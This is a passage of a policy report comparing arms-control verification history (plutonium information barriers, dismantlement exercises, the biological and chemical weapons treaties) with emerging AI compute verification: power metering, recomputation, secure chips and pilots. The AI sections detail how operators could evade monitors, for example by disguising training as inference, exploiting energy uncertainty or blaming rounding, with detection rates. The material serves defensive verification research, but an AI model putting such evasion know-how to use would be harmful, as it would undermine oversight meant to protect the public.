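| UK-Norway exercises, from 2007 | Rehearsed inspections and prototype equipment | Britain and Norway | No particular agreement | Lessons for later research |
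| International partnership, from 2014 | Procedures, papers and exercises | About 30 countries | Future disarmament treaties | No treaty so far |
| Biological weapons study, 1992–93 | An assessment of 21 possible measures | Experts from the treaty's parties | A binding protocol | Negotiations began in 1995 and failed in 2001 |
| Chemical weapons Preparatory Commission, 1993–97 | Trained inspectors, equipment and manuals | The treaty's signatories | Entry into force | Achieved in April 1997 |

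### The Trilateral Initiative

By the mid-1990s the United States and Russia both had plutonium from nuclear weapons they no longer needed. Permanent international inspection would assure each country that the other was not turning it back into warheads. In 1993 the United States had opened two tonnes of plutonium and ten tonnes of highly enriched uranium to inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but it could withdraw the material at will, according to *The Trilateral Initiative*, an account by Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the project. Much of the other plutonium was still in weapon parts, whose shape and composition are secret. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids nuclear powers to help other countries build weapons, so neither government could let the IAEA's international staff examine the parts.

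Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's atomic energy minister, launched the project with the US energy secretary and the head of the IAEA, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Progress Report on IAEA-US-Russia Trilateral Initiative* (1997). He had already done similar work as leader of the Soviet team that went to Nevada in 1988 (Steiger, *Joint Verification Experiment*, 2019).

The experts first looked for an instrument that could confirm the plutonium without being able to detect anything secret. They found none, so they decided to make sensitive measurements and hide them from the inspectors with an information barrier. *The IAEA and Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (Chalmers, 2015) defines this as a device that processes the data and gives only a pass or fail answer. *Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew, 2021) reports that the group settled on three questions: whether a container holds plutonium,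 whether the plutonium is weapons-grade, and whether there is more of it than an agreed minimum.

The first instrument sorts gamma rays by energy. Each form of plutonium gives off gamma rays at its own set of energies, so the instrument can show that plutonium is present. The relative strength of the rays gives the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240, which the experts required to be at least ten to one for weapons-grade material. The second instrument counts neutrons. Plutonium nuclei sometimes split by themselves and release several neutrons at once. The rate of these bursts, combined with the gamma-ray results, gives the mass of the plutonium.

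In the prototype, both measurements took place inside a large closed box. Electronics compared each result with an unclassified limit and lit a green lamp for yes or a red one for no. Inspectors saw neither the object nor the data, and the system shut itself down if anyone opened it.

Suppose the agreed minimum is 2 kg and a container holds 3.4 kg. Inspectors see a green lamp, which means the container holds at least 2 kg. They would see the same lamp if it held 2.1 kg or 5 kg. The minimum has to stay fixed, because inspectors who could change it between measurements could soon narrow down the true mass. A pass at 3 kg and a fail at 4 kg, for example, would show that the mass is between 3 and 4 kg.

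The experts also had to decide how many containers to check. They assumed that a government could gain a strategic advantage by taking back about 1% of the monitored material. If a site stores 5,000 containers and the host has secretly emptied 50, inspectors who check 300 at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the empty ones (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95).

The method worked only for plutonium, and a green lamp did not prove that the object had ever been part of a warhead. The group had considered identifying particular warhead models but decided that this would create much greater security problems.

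The host also had to trust that the box was not storing secrets, and the inspectors had to trust that the host had not rigged it to show green for anything. If the IAEA supplied the equipment, Mayhew explains, American or Russian specialists would examine it by undisclosed methods and might refuse to return it or to say what was wrong with it. The three parties agreed that they would have to design, build and test it together, but when the project ended they were still debating how to make sure it could be trusted. They had also not agreed on a budget, or on when plutonium becomes so hard to recover that inspections can stop. One unofficial estimate put the cost at $10 million a year, less than a tenth of what the test-ban Commission spends, so money can hardly have been the main obstacle.

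In 2000, the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty called for the Trilateral Initiative to be completed and implemented, according to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014). By November 2001, the United States and Russia were close to settling on a model inspection agreement and had largely worked out how inspections would begin at one storage site in each country. But both countries had new presidents by then. The Bush administration did not support the disarmament agenda that included the initiative, and the Putin administration was less interested than its predecessor. A separate 2000 deal between the two countries on disposing of plutonium had also drawn attention away.

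In September 2002 the two governments closed the project and declared it a success. The experts said in their final report that they had found "no technical problem" that would prevent the IAEA from doing the inspections. The governments never negotiated the agreements that were supposed to follow. Shea said in a later talk, also titled *The Trilateral Initiative* (2014), that the new administrations chose to "end the effort, call it a success, and walk away".

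Mayhew blames bad timing, because political support ran out before the experts had finished. On this view, laboratories should keep working when relations are poor so that the tools are ready when relations improve. The scientists did keep working, and they demonstrated the prototype in 2009, when relations between Washington and Moscow were improving. The two governments signed New START in 2010, but the prototype was built for an agreement on surplus plutonium, which that treaty did not cover.

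The case is also difficult for the argument that better tools make deals possible. An information barrier greatly reduces the conflict that Coe and Vaynman describe, because it can show compliance while revealing very little else. *IAEA Verification of Fissile Material in Support of Nuclear Disarmament* (Rockwood and Shea, 2015) presented the system as ready for any nuclear-armed state to adopt after settling the final details. Six years later, Mayhew still reported no use of it.

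### Rehearsals without a treaty

In 2005 Britain offered to work with other countries on verifying warhead dismantlement. It began research with Norway two years later, according to the UK-Norway Initiative (2012). Hoibraten (2011) describes the project as the first of its kind between a nuclear power and a country without nuclear weapons.

Britain could not let Norway learn how British warheads work, so the two countries swapped roles. In June 2009 Norway played a nuclear power called "Torland" and hosted a mock dismantlement, while British inspectors represented "Luvania", a country without nuclear weapons. The inspectors tested two jointly designed information barriers, according to the UK-Norway Initiative (2010). Britain played the host the following year, in an exercise that focused more on how safety and security rules interfere with inspections, according to a presentation from JAEA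 (2016), Japan's atomic energy agency.

Such exercises can reveal problems that no instrument will solve. *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes an American and British exercise in 2010 and 2011 that showed how easily participants can lose confidence in the process. This problem is likely to be worse between rivals with real warheads than in a rehearsal between close allies.

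The larger project grew out of work by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, which in 2014 recommended an international effort on verification. The US State Department announced the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification that December. By 2024 it had 30 member countries and the European Union, according to Switzerland and the United States' *International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2024). Its experts divided dismantling a warhead into 14 steps and worked out how to monitor them. They also invented a country with 500 warheads, called Ipindovia. One working group studied how to verify that it had given them all up, and another how to verify that it had kept to 500.

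Corey Hinderstein, who led the 2014 study and later became a senior US nuclear official, argued that breakthroughs in verification can help create opportunities for arms control. But in *Remarks at the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, Hinderstein (2024) judged that major agreements with China and Russia were unlikely in the near term. Both countries observed the partnership's first phase, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *(10) Verifications of Nuclear Weapons Reductions*, but neither was a member in 2024. The partnership has therefore mostly built expertise in countries without nuclear weapons.

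Shea warned in 2008 that if governments revived the Trilateral Initiative as a study, with no obligations, it might become "a perpetual experiment". The partnership is at some risk of becoming one too. Its members planned a fourth phase for 2026, the year New START expired. Switzerland and the United States describe participation as progress on members' disarmament duties under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but a nuclear power can take part without giving up any weapons.

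This resembles a substitution effect, except that the governments gain political credit instead of information. There is no evidence that the United States, Britain or France would have disarmed further without the partnership. The credit hasn't been worth much lately either, since the treaty's 2026 review conference ended without agreement (Arms Control Association, *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle*, 2026).

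### The biological weapons study

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but provides no inspectors. In 1991 its parties asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to examine possible verification measures from a scientific and technical standpoint. The group met four times in Geneva and assessed 21 measures, according to its *Report* (1993), ranging from satellite surveillance and reviews of scientific publications to interviews, sampling and on-site inspections. VEREX assessed these measures on paper and did not build instruments or a monitoring network.

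The study led to negotiations within about a year, the clearest momentum effect among the five cases. SIPRI called its successful conclusion a significant step towards strengthening the convention. A majority of the 134 parties could call a special conference to consider the report (FAS 1993), and the conference met in September 1994. It created a new group to draft proposals for a legally binding agreement. Under its mandate, the group was to consider the measures that VEREX had evaluated (reproduced in Dando and Whitby 2025).

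The negotiations began in 1995. On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol and said that no changes to the text would make it acceptable. The talks stopped soon afterwards. American officials argued that the inspections would not catch a determined cheat, and that they would expose companies' secrets and research on defences against biological weapons. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, they thought the protocol would reveal too little about violations and too much other information. Both worries have a basis in the technology, because much of the equipment used to make vaccines can also make weapons.

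The parties had also shown limited enthusiasm for openness before the talks began. SIPRI found that only 12 countries had taken part in all seven rounds of their voluntary information exchange by 1993. VEREX could reach consensus on a list of options because nobody had to accept any of them, but the negotiators had to choose among them.

Nobody has cancelled the negotiating mandate. A newer body, the BWC Working Group, is discussing compliance and verification again, and its *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) notes that the group's creation leaves the old mandate unaffected.

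### The chemical weapons Preparatory Commission

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993, and its signatories set up a Preparatory Commission in The Hague. Like the test-ban Commission, it was provisional. It wrote inspection procedures, bought equipment and trained inspectors. It lasted only four years because the treaty could enter into force once any 65 states had ratified it. Hungary became the 65th on 31 October 1996, and the treaty entered into force 180 days later, on 29 April 1997.

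That rule pressed countries to ratify before the treaty took effect, whereas under the test ban's rule a holdout loses little by waiting. A country that stayed out of the chemical weapons treaty would have no seat on the new organisation's governing council, could not supply inspectors, and would face limits on trade in some chemicals. The US Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, five days before it took effect. Russia ratified in November.

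The 44 states that must ratify the test ban before it can take effect include Egypt, Israel and North Korea, none of which has ratified the chemical weapons treaty. If the chemical weapons treaty had required the same 44 ratifications, it would still not be in force, and its inspectors might still be carrying out only practice inspections.

The treaties differed in more than their entry rules. Congress had ordered the destruction of most American chemical weapons in 1985, so ratifying required the United States to give up less than ending nuclear testing would have. The American chemical industry also supported the treaty. The Commission's preparations were still incomplete in April 1997, with many disagreements about procedure unresolved. Governments brought the treaty into force anyway, so a verification system evidently doesn't have to be finished before states will bind themselves.

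### Agreements that came before their verification

Governments have also made agreements with no verification system, such as the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because officials saw little military use for them, so it could accept a ban that it had no means of enforcing. The Soviet Union also joined, then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and no inspectors had a right to check. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. GAO, the US Congress's auditor, concluded in *Arms Control* (1993) that the convention might need some form of verification to be effective.

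The SALT I agreements of 1972 relied on satellites that the United States and the Soviet Union already had. The two sides promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide weapons from them, and they limited things that satellites could count, such as missile silos. They did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, which satellites could not see, and both countries later added many more. In 1983, however, US satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the accompanying treaty on missile defences, and the Soviet Union admitted the breach six years later.

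The Non-Proliferation Treaty combined an existing inspectorate with new rules. It entered into force in March 1970, and an IAEA committee then wrote the model agreement for inspecting countries that had promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. The committee could draw on the IAEA's experience of inspecting civilian reactors. The treaty also set deadlines for the inspection agreements, so the political commitment forced the technical work to proceed.

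### How much the comparison can show

These cases suggest that governments can reach agreements without purpose-built verification, and that building it does not produce an agreement by itself. The biological weapons ban also shows the harm of going without it. The most important factor seems to be whether the governments that can block an agreement want it, which fits Gallagher's account of the test ban. Early work helped most when governments had already made a political decision that called for it, as with the chemical weapons treaty, whose signatories had started a process tied to set dates.

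The sample is small, and the failures aren't independent. The Bush administration rejected the biological weapons protocol, helped close the Trilateral Initiative and opposed the test ban, all within two years of taking office. The 2000 American election may therefore explain much of what looks like a pattern, and a different result might have changed two of the five outcomes.

Governments also tend to commission long verification studies when an agreement is difficult and skip them when it's easy. Early verification would then be correlated with failure even if it improved every agreement's chances, much as hospital patients are sicker than other people without hospitals being the cause. Failed projects are also easier to recognise as cases where verification was built first, because when a tool ends up in a treaty, as the missile sensor did in the INF Treaty, people usually remember it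 as part of the negotiation.

Some of the efforts that seem to have failed may only be delayed. The seismologists who prepared for the test ban started meeting in 1976, and in 1990, after 14 years of experiments, no treaty negotiations were under way. The international partnership on nuclear disarmament will be only 12 years old in December 2026.

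## What can AI compute monitoring check, and what has been piloted?

People building verification for AI have no treaty text to work from, so they start with claims that a future agreement might require someone to prove. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a post from a British hardware company, gives three examples: that a set of chips is only running finished models (inference) and not training new ones, that the model on those chips is a particular one that has passed agreed tests, and that a training run follows agreed code and data. By late 2026 researchers could check parts of all three claims, but mostly in tests on single chips or a few servers, not on the thousands of chips used to train advanced models.

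Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) break such claims into smaller questions in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. A verifier has to establish that the declared work happened as described, that the models, code and data meet the rules, and that no undeclared work is happening in known or unknown data centres. They propose six largely independent layers of checking, so that if one fails, others still cover the same question: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. But they expected that a cheating state could probably get round the three technical layers until researchers had made substantial progress.

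A true claim can also fail to address the danger. Baker and colleagues point out that proving a model used less than a set amount of compute does not show that the limit made anyone safer. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a draft design by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that overall figures such as the share of compute spent on training reveal little about whether someone is running an unapproved model. It therefore calls for a system that can identify each piece of work.

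In the table, "demonstrated" means a method has worked in a test on real hardware, and "proposed" means it exists only as a design.

| Method | What the verifier examines | What the verifier learns | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power metering | The current or energy that chips draw | Whether the pattern fits the declared work, and a rough limit on hidden work | Demonstrated on single chips |
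| Network taps with recomputation | Fingerprints of all data entering and leaving, and a random sample of work to rerun | Whether the declared program produced the recorded output | Recomputation demonstrated; complete system proposed, with a pilot under way |
| Confidential-computing chips | A signed report from the chip | Which code and model an operator loaded | Deployed commercially; proposed for use between rival states |
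| Neutral data centre | Results of secret tests on secret data | Whether the work passed | Proposed |
| Human inspection | Buildings, chips, cables and staff | How many chips there are and how they connect | Deployed in other arms control; proposed for AI |
| Outside search | Satellite images, power supplies and intelligence | Whether an undeclared site may exist | Deployed by states for other purposes; unproven against hidden AI sites |

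### Reading the power supply

A chip's power use changes with the work it is doing, and a verifier can measure that power use without relying on the operator's software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200, a powerful AI chip. They recorded 930 five-second samples covering 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of computing. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even when the models were new to it. The clearest sign of training was the chip updating the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

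The researchers also tried four ways of disguising training as inference, testing each one on a detector trained on the other three. The detector caught at least 99% of the disguised training for three of the disguises. For the fourth, it caught between 48% and 88%, depending on the model, and at least 98% after the researchers added a rule aimed at the update step. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, which would set a cheater back even if the detector missed them.

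A detector like this has to know in advance what forbidden work looks like. Another approach is to record the declared work and flag anything that differs from it. Scher and Thiergart suggested this in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), but doubted that power readings would be reliable against a well-resourced state. Kimpson tested the idea in November on one H200, with 23.4 hours of recordings, and reported the results in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026). On the test day, the monitor caught all 188 complete episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically after three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

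This is an impressive result for a method that was given no examples of training, but the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of those 8.8 hours. The model also had only 168 million parameters, whereas Gargiulo and Kulp's smallest had 4 billion. The false alarm rate would be a serious problem in a data centre. At one false alarm per 8.8 hours per chip, separate monitors on 10,000 chips would raise more than 1,000 an hour.

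The method also depends on accurate reference recordings. When Kimpson left idle time out of the reference, the monitor raised an alarm for nearly all the idle time, so a verifier would have noticed the mistake. But when the reference contained forbidden work, the monitor could miss hidden training without raising any alarm on declared work. A verifier therefore has to witness the recordings being made and regularly test the monitor with known examples. Warhead inspectors who compare a weapon with a reference item similarly need to know first that the item is genuine.

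An alarm from this kind of monitor means only that the chip did something undeclared, which could be training or a harmless change that someone forgot to report. Gargiulo and Kulp's kind of detector identifies training specifically, but it can be wrong about unfamiliar work. When Kimpson tried one of their two published detectors on a permitted task, processing users' prompts, it labelled every sample as training.

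It is harder to work out from power use how much computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from the fact that a meter measures total energy, while the energy needed for one operation varies with the data, the number format and the chip's settings. An operator can therefore explain some of the energy used for hidden work as unusually expensive declared work. In simplified form, the energy readings allow hidden work of up to

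*H* = (*uD* + *v*) / *c*

where *D* is the number of declared operations, *u* is the uncertainty about how much energy each one takes, *v* is the uncertainty about cooling and other overheads, and *c* is the least energy that a hidden operation could take. Hidden work must also fit into the machine's spare time.

Suppose a machine could do 100 units of work in a day and its operator declares 50. The verifier knows only that each unit of work takes between 0.8 and 1.2 units of energy, so *u*, the width of that range, is 0.4. If the verifier knows the overheads exactly and each unit of hidden work takes at least 0.8 units of energy, the meter could miss up to 25 units of hidden work (0.4 × 50 / 0.8). If the verifier reruns the declared work and narrows *u* to 0.04, that limit falls to 2.5 units.

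Kimpson and colleagues used measurements from NVIDIA A100 chips and found that power readings alone could leave room for hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because some number formats run faster than the declared one. It fell to 0.059 with all the extra restrictions they considered, including rerunning the declared work under known conditions. In a 100,000-chip data centre, that is still equivalent to 5,900 chips. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites of around 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large training run.

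### Recording and rerunning the work

Rerunning declared work requires a trustworthy record of that work. In Cankaya's design, network taps copy the data entering and leaving the operator's AI servers and convert it into hashes, short strings that act as fingerprints of the data. The operator keeps the data, and the verifier receives only the hashes, which aren't enough to recover it. Anyone who later receives the original data can recompute the hashes to confirm that it hasn't changed.

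Later the verifier picks some records at random. The operator has to bring the original data for those records into a sealed facility, where computers check it against the hashes, rerun the declared program on the recorded inputs and compare the results with the recorded outputs. The facility releases only the kind of result both sides agreed on beforehand, such as pass or fail. An operator who can't produce the data, or whose program gives different outputs, has to explain why.

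*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a similar idea, in which a gateway device captures the traffic. It covers whether declared work happened as claimed and whether a known data centre did anything else. It does not cover which work an agreement should allow or whether the declared work complies.

Rerunning an AI model on the same input can produce a different output. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one model on the same input produced 80 different answers, even with random choice switched off. In normal use, a model also picks each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random.

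To handle the randomness, the operator and verifier use the same random numbers. More than 98% of the tokens then match exactly, and where one differs, there are usually only two or three plausible alternatives. The software scores how far each of the operator's tokens is from the one the verifier would have chosen, then averages the scores over many tokens. Within 300 tokens, it could almost perfectly detect that an operator had substituted a cheaper, compressed version of a model. Checking a text is also often three to five times faster than generating it, because the verifier can process the finished text all at once.

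The remaining mismatches matter because a cheater could blame rounding for a deliberate change. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that a verifier who knows certain key settings can exactly reproduce the results of modern inference software. If this holds across the hardware in real data centres, operators will lose much of that excuse, but they will have to keep more detailed records.

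Training is harder to check because each step depends on all the earlier ones. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a way for customers to check a company that adapts models for them. The company divides training into blocks and records hashes. A customer can then rerun any block from its recorded starting state and see whether it leads to the recorded end state, within a tolerance for rounding. This method could be used to check a claim that a training run follows agreed code and data. For a frontier model, though, rerunning even one block might require a large trusted cluster, and the verifier would still have to decide whether the code and data were acceptable. Baker and colleagues list detecting misleading code and data as an unsolved problem.

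### How many samples are enough?

A verifier needs to rerun only a small random sample of the recorded work. If a fraction *f* of the pieces breaks the rules and the verifier chooses *n* pieces at random, the chance that all of them follow the rules is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so the chance of catching at least one violation is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. As with the Trilateral Initiative's plutonium containers, 300 checks give about a 95% chance of catching a violation when 1% of the pieces break the rules.

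The total number of pieces hardly matters, so 300 checks would be as good for a data centre that handles millions of requests a day as for a much smaller one. Smaller violations need many more checks. For a violation of 0.1%, the verifier needs about 3,000 to have the same 95% chance of catching it.

The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The taps capture all the relevant work. Sampling cannot find work that left no record.
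- The operator cannot predict which pieces the verifier will choose, or change the records afterwards.
- Rerunning a forbidden piece always exposes it. If it does so only half the time, the chance of detection with 300 checks falls from 95% to 78%.
- The violation takes up 1% of the work over the whole period that the verifier samples. If an operator breaks the rules on only one day of a year, *f* is about 0.27%, and 300 checks spread over the year have only a 56% chance of catching it.
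- Honest work never fails a check. If one honest piece in 1,000 fails by accident, there is a 26% chance of at least one false alarm in 300 checks.

The last assumption could cause political trouble. Cankaya points out that a failed check does not show whether the cause was cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray. If a verifier excuses every failure as a fault, it will do little to deter cheating, but if it treats every fault as cheating, the agreement will collapse. The two sides would therefore need to agree on a series of further checks that ends in a clear finding. The test-ban treaty sets out such a procedure, but nobody can use it, and the dispute over the alleged Chinese test shows how hard it is to settle an ambiguous signal without it.

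Cankaya's case for sampling assumes that the operator wants to keep its cheating secret. Such an operator has to avoid detection every time, because being caught once would expose it. A government that is ready to leave the agreement anyway has less to lose from being caught, so sampling would give warning of its plans but would not deter it.

### Secure chips and neutral ground

Some AI chips can provide evidence about the computations they run. Their confidential computing features keep a program and its data in a protected area that even the machine's owner can't read. The chip can also issue a signed statement identifying the software it loaded, a process called attestation. An operator could use this statement to show that its chips are running an approved model without handing over the model. Recent NVIDIA chips have these features, and companies already use them commercially.

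*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) nevertheless concludes that the technique needs more research before governments could rely on it to check AI work, mainly because the versions it reviewed did not support work spread over several chips, and large training runs need hundreds or thousands. Security is also a difficulty, because confidential computing was designed to protect business customers, not state secrets. Harack thinks it is probably good enough to begin verifying commercial models, but would not bet on it if the United States or China tried hard to break it.

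New chip features could be more secure, but Harack and colleagues expect that chips with them would take several years to make up a meaningful share of the world's supply. The verifier would also have to trust the manufacturer, because nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. A rival state would worry about what else the designers had put in.

Their own scheme tries to avoid these problems. It pessimistically assumes that developers can train large models across many small sites, that AI methods will improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover that work too. The operator's data centre must produce cryptographic commitments, which are hashes or similar strings that fix what the data was without revealing it. Either confidential-computing chips or network devices could produce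 them. The operator later takes the data to a neutral data centre that both sides have helped to build, inspect and guard. Computers there confirm that the data matches the commitments, run the verifier's tests on it and release only the results.

The tests can also stay secret. This is useful because a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon might itself contain dangerous knowledge, and an operator who knew the questions could prepare the model to pass.

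A neutral data centre would work much like the Trilateral Initiative's box with red and green lamps, and it would raise the same doubts about stored secrets and rigged results. It would also be far more complicated than the box, and Scher and Thiergart call this kind of shared infrastructure "a tall order".

Cankaya would have each side bring processors from its own supply chain, so that rivals don't have to trust the same chips. Several processors would repeat the most sensitive steps, and any difference in their results would be a warning. Guards, cameras and physical barriers would stop the equipment from sending secrets out. This replaces a very hard chip design problem with a large amount of practical security work, which governments have more experience with.

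### Inspectors and hidden sites

The least technical methods could start soonest. Scher and Thiergart write that inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none are removed. Inspectors can't see what a chip is calculating, but Scher and Thiergart argue that more physical access can often make up for missing technology. The main obstacle is that governments and companies would have to let the inspectors in.

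Inspectors could also check physical limits on what a data centre can do. Chips that train a model together must exchange enormous amounts of data, while a model answering questions in text sends out very little. Scher and Thiergart suggest allowing fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips but only a slow one to the outside. An inspector could confirm the cabling without reading any code. But developers are learning to train models with less communication, and the limits would hinder legitimate work that moves a lot of data.

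Interviews and whistleblower programmes need little new technology either. Baker and colleagues consider them, along with intelligence, the most readily available verification layers, but say nobody knows how well they would work. Their effectiveness depends largely on how many people a violation requires and how loyal those people are. Reports from staff might be the only warning of a violation that no instrument covers.

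All the methods described so far work only at known sites, so any other sites have to be found from outside. Satellites can photograph large buildings and power lines, and intelligence agencies can intercept messages and recruit informants. In Harack and colleagues' view, these methods give a general picture of a country's AI activity and make false declarations riskier, but cannot reliably reveal what rival data centres are computing. Monitoring AI would therefore rely mainly on access to sites, whereas under the nuclear test ban distant stations do most of the monitoring and inspectors would deal with the doubtful cases.

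A small or disguised data centre would be harder to find than a large one, and several could work together. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer to track chips from the few factories that make them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also lists control over the movement of AI hardware among its main options. Chip registries and location checks would track the chips, and a gap in them would weaken every other method, because power meters and network taps are useless at a site inspectors don't know about.

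### The pilots

Amodo is building a pilot recomputation system in Sheffield. It combines network taps with the DiFR method on a rack of H200 chips and focuses on inference. The company is also working on power analysis, tap design and ways to prove that an operator has wiped a machine's memory. Its announcement describes the equipment but gives no results.

Its partner Lucid Computing, a start-up, has announced a test aimed more directly at cheating. The company's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes equipment for two servers, each with eight NVIDIA H100 chips, at a government-funded research institute. The system will check where the chips are, whether their work matches a declared list of jobs, and which model they have loaded. It combines secure chips, network monitoring and power readings so that no single component has to be trusted.

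The institute's security team will then attack the system, using a test plan that it sets itself and Lucid will not review in advance. The partners have promised to publish the results even if the system fails. The targets include estimating computing work from power use to within 10%, and detecting if anyone moves the chips or sends more data than agreed. The project has 18 months. Lucid Computing says the result would fall short of what a treaty needs, because 16 chips are not a frontier cluster and the system cannot detect undeclared machines.

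The institute's independence is the most valuable part of the plan. A company that tests a monitor it designed has an interest in the outcome, and may not think of the best attacks. In the power experiments, Gargiulo, Kulp and Kimpson devised the disguises they then tried to detect. They published both weak and strong results, and Kimpson notes that none of the disguises in the November test adapted to the detector.

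Harack reports that in a third pilot, the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic showed that organisations could inspect a piece of code together and then run it on data that each kept secret from the others. He does not say what hardware they used or how fast the system ran, but he believes that companies and oversight bodies could use the approach at scale today. An outside body could use it to test a model's safety while both the tests and the model stay secret. The pilot does not show whether a data centre is secretly doing other work, and because the participants were cooperating, it provides little evidence of how rivals would behave.

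These pilots leave most of the practical work undone. According to Lucid, Amodo's status review of the field found good progress on algorithms for rerunning work, but rated the security of the rerunning computers, the installation of taps, and physical security and audits as "not on track". Independent experts had not started test attacks on recomputation systems.

### Time, money and people

Estimates of how long the work will take differ mainly because they refer to different things. Harack and colleagues think engineers could design, build and install devices outside the chips in as little as several months of focused effort, but they expect a full system to take years. Scher and Thiergart also judge that most methods need years of research, but they estimate under two years to design and test one kind of secure add-on processor that engineers could fit to existing chips. Cankaya wants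 deployment to take weeks or months once the design is ready. Lucid's 18 months for two servers suggests that the shorter estimates leave out much of the time needed for independent attacks and repairs.

Harack and colleagues believe that countries could already verify a promise to pool AI resources for a shared project, because the project's members would see how the project used those resources. But they expect only limited verification of AI-enabled weapons, even after five years of serious effort.

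Nobody has built a full system, so the cost figures are still targets. Cankaya expects that governments and companies will accept a system only if it costs less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For a data centre with $10 billion of hardware, those limits are $1 billion and $100 million.

Tom Milton estimates in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (August 2026) that the world has spent less than £15 million on technical research into verifying international AI agreements. He counts about 15 full-time engineers and fewer than a dozen projects in the field. Milton runs Amodo and is asking the British government to invest in this research, so he has an interest in showing that the field is small and that £10 million would achieve a lot.

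More people are interested in verification than the engineers Milton counted. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers attended a meeting in May on trustworthy evidence about AI systems, though many probably work on verification only part of the time. Even if Milton's spending figure is several times too low, the field has spent less in its history than the test-ban Commission spends in a year. The Commission uses its money to maintain a network that seismologists spent decades developing, whereas AI researchers still have to find out which of their methods will survive a serious attack.

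## Why build AI verification now, and what do critics answer?

Some people inside the companies that AI verification tools would monitor support spending more on verification now. Their case is good for research and testing, which cost little compared with the harm of not having the tools when they are needed. It is a weaker reason to expect an agreement.

### The July 2026 statement

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a one-sentence request that the US government back international work on tools, both technical and governmental, that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories explain that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They add that society might want more time, but companies and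 countries are under pressure not to slow down alone.

An early copy listed 1,171 names, and the count later passed 1,300. The signatories include Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The newsletter The AI Daily Brief pointed out that they signed as individuals, not for their employers. However, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

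The signatories do not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but want the option of slowing down later. The signatories do not specify a limit, deadline or budget, and they do not use the word "verification". An official could meet their request by paying for power meters, drafting emergency laws or opening talks with China. This vagueness probably helped attract signatures from rival companies, but it makes the signatures weak evidence of support for any particular agreement.

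Amodei (2026) went further in September, writing in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. But at the end of November he still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

### US-China diplomacy in 2026

Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026 ended "without a formal AI agreement", according to *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). The two governments agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a meeting due in November, and to a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that their announcements match closely, except that the White House calls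 AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for it. As of mid-November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again that month in Shenzhen. On 20 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) also quotes him as saying that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". A week later, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither government had explained how this would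 work.

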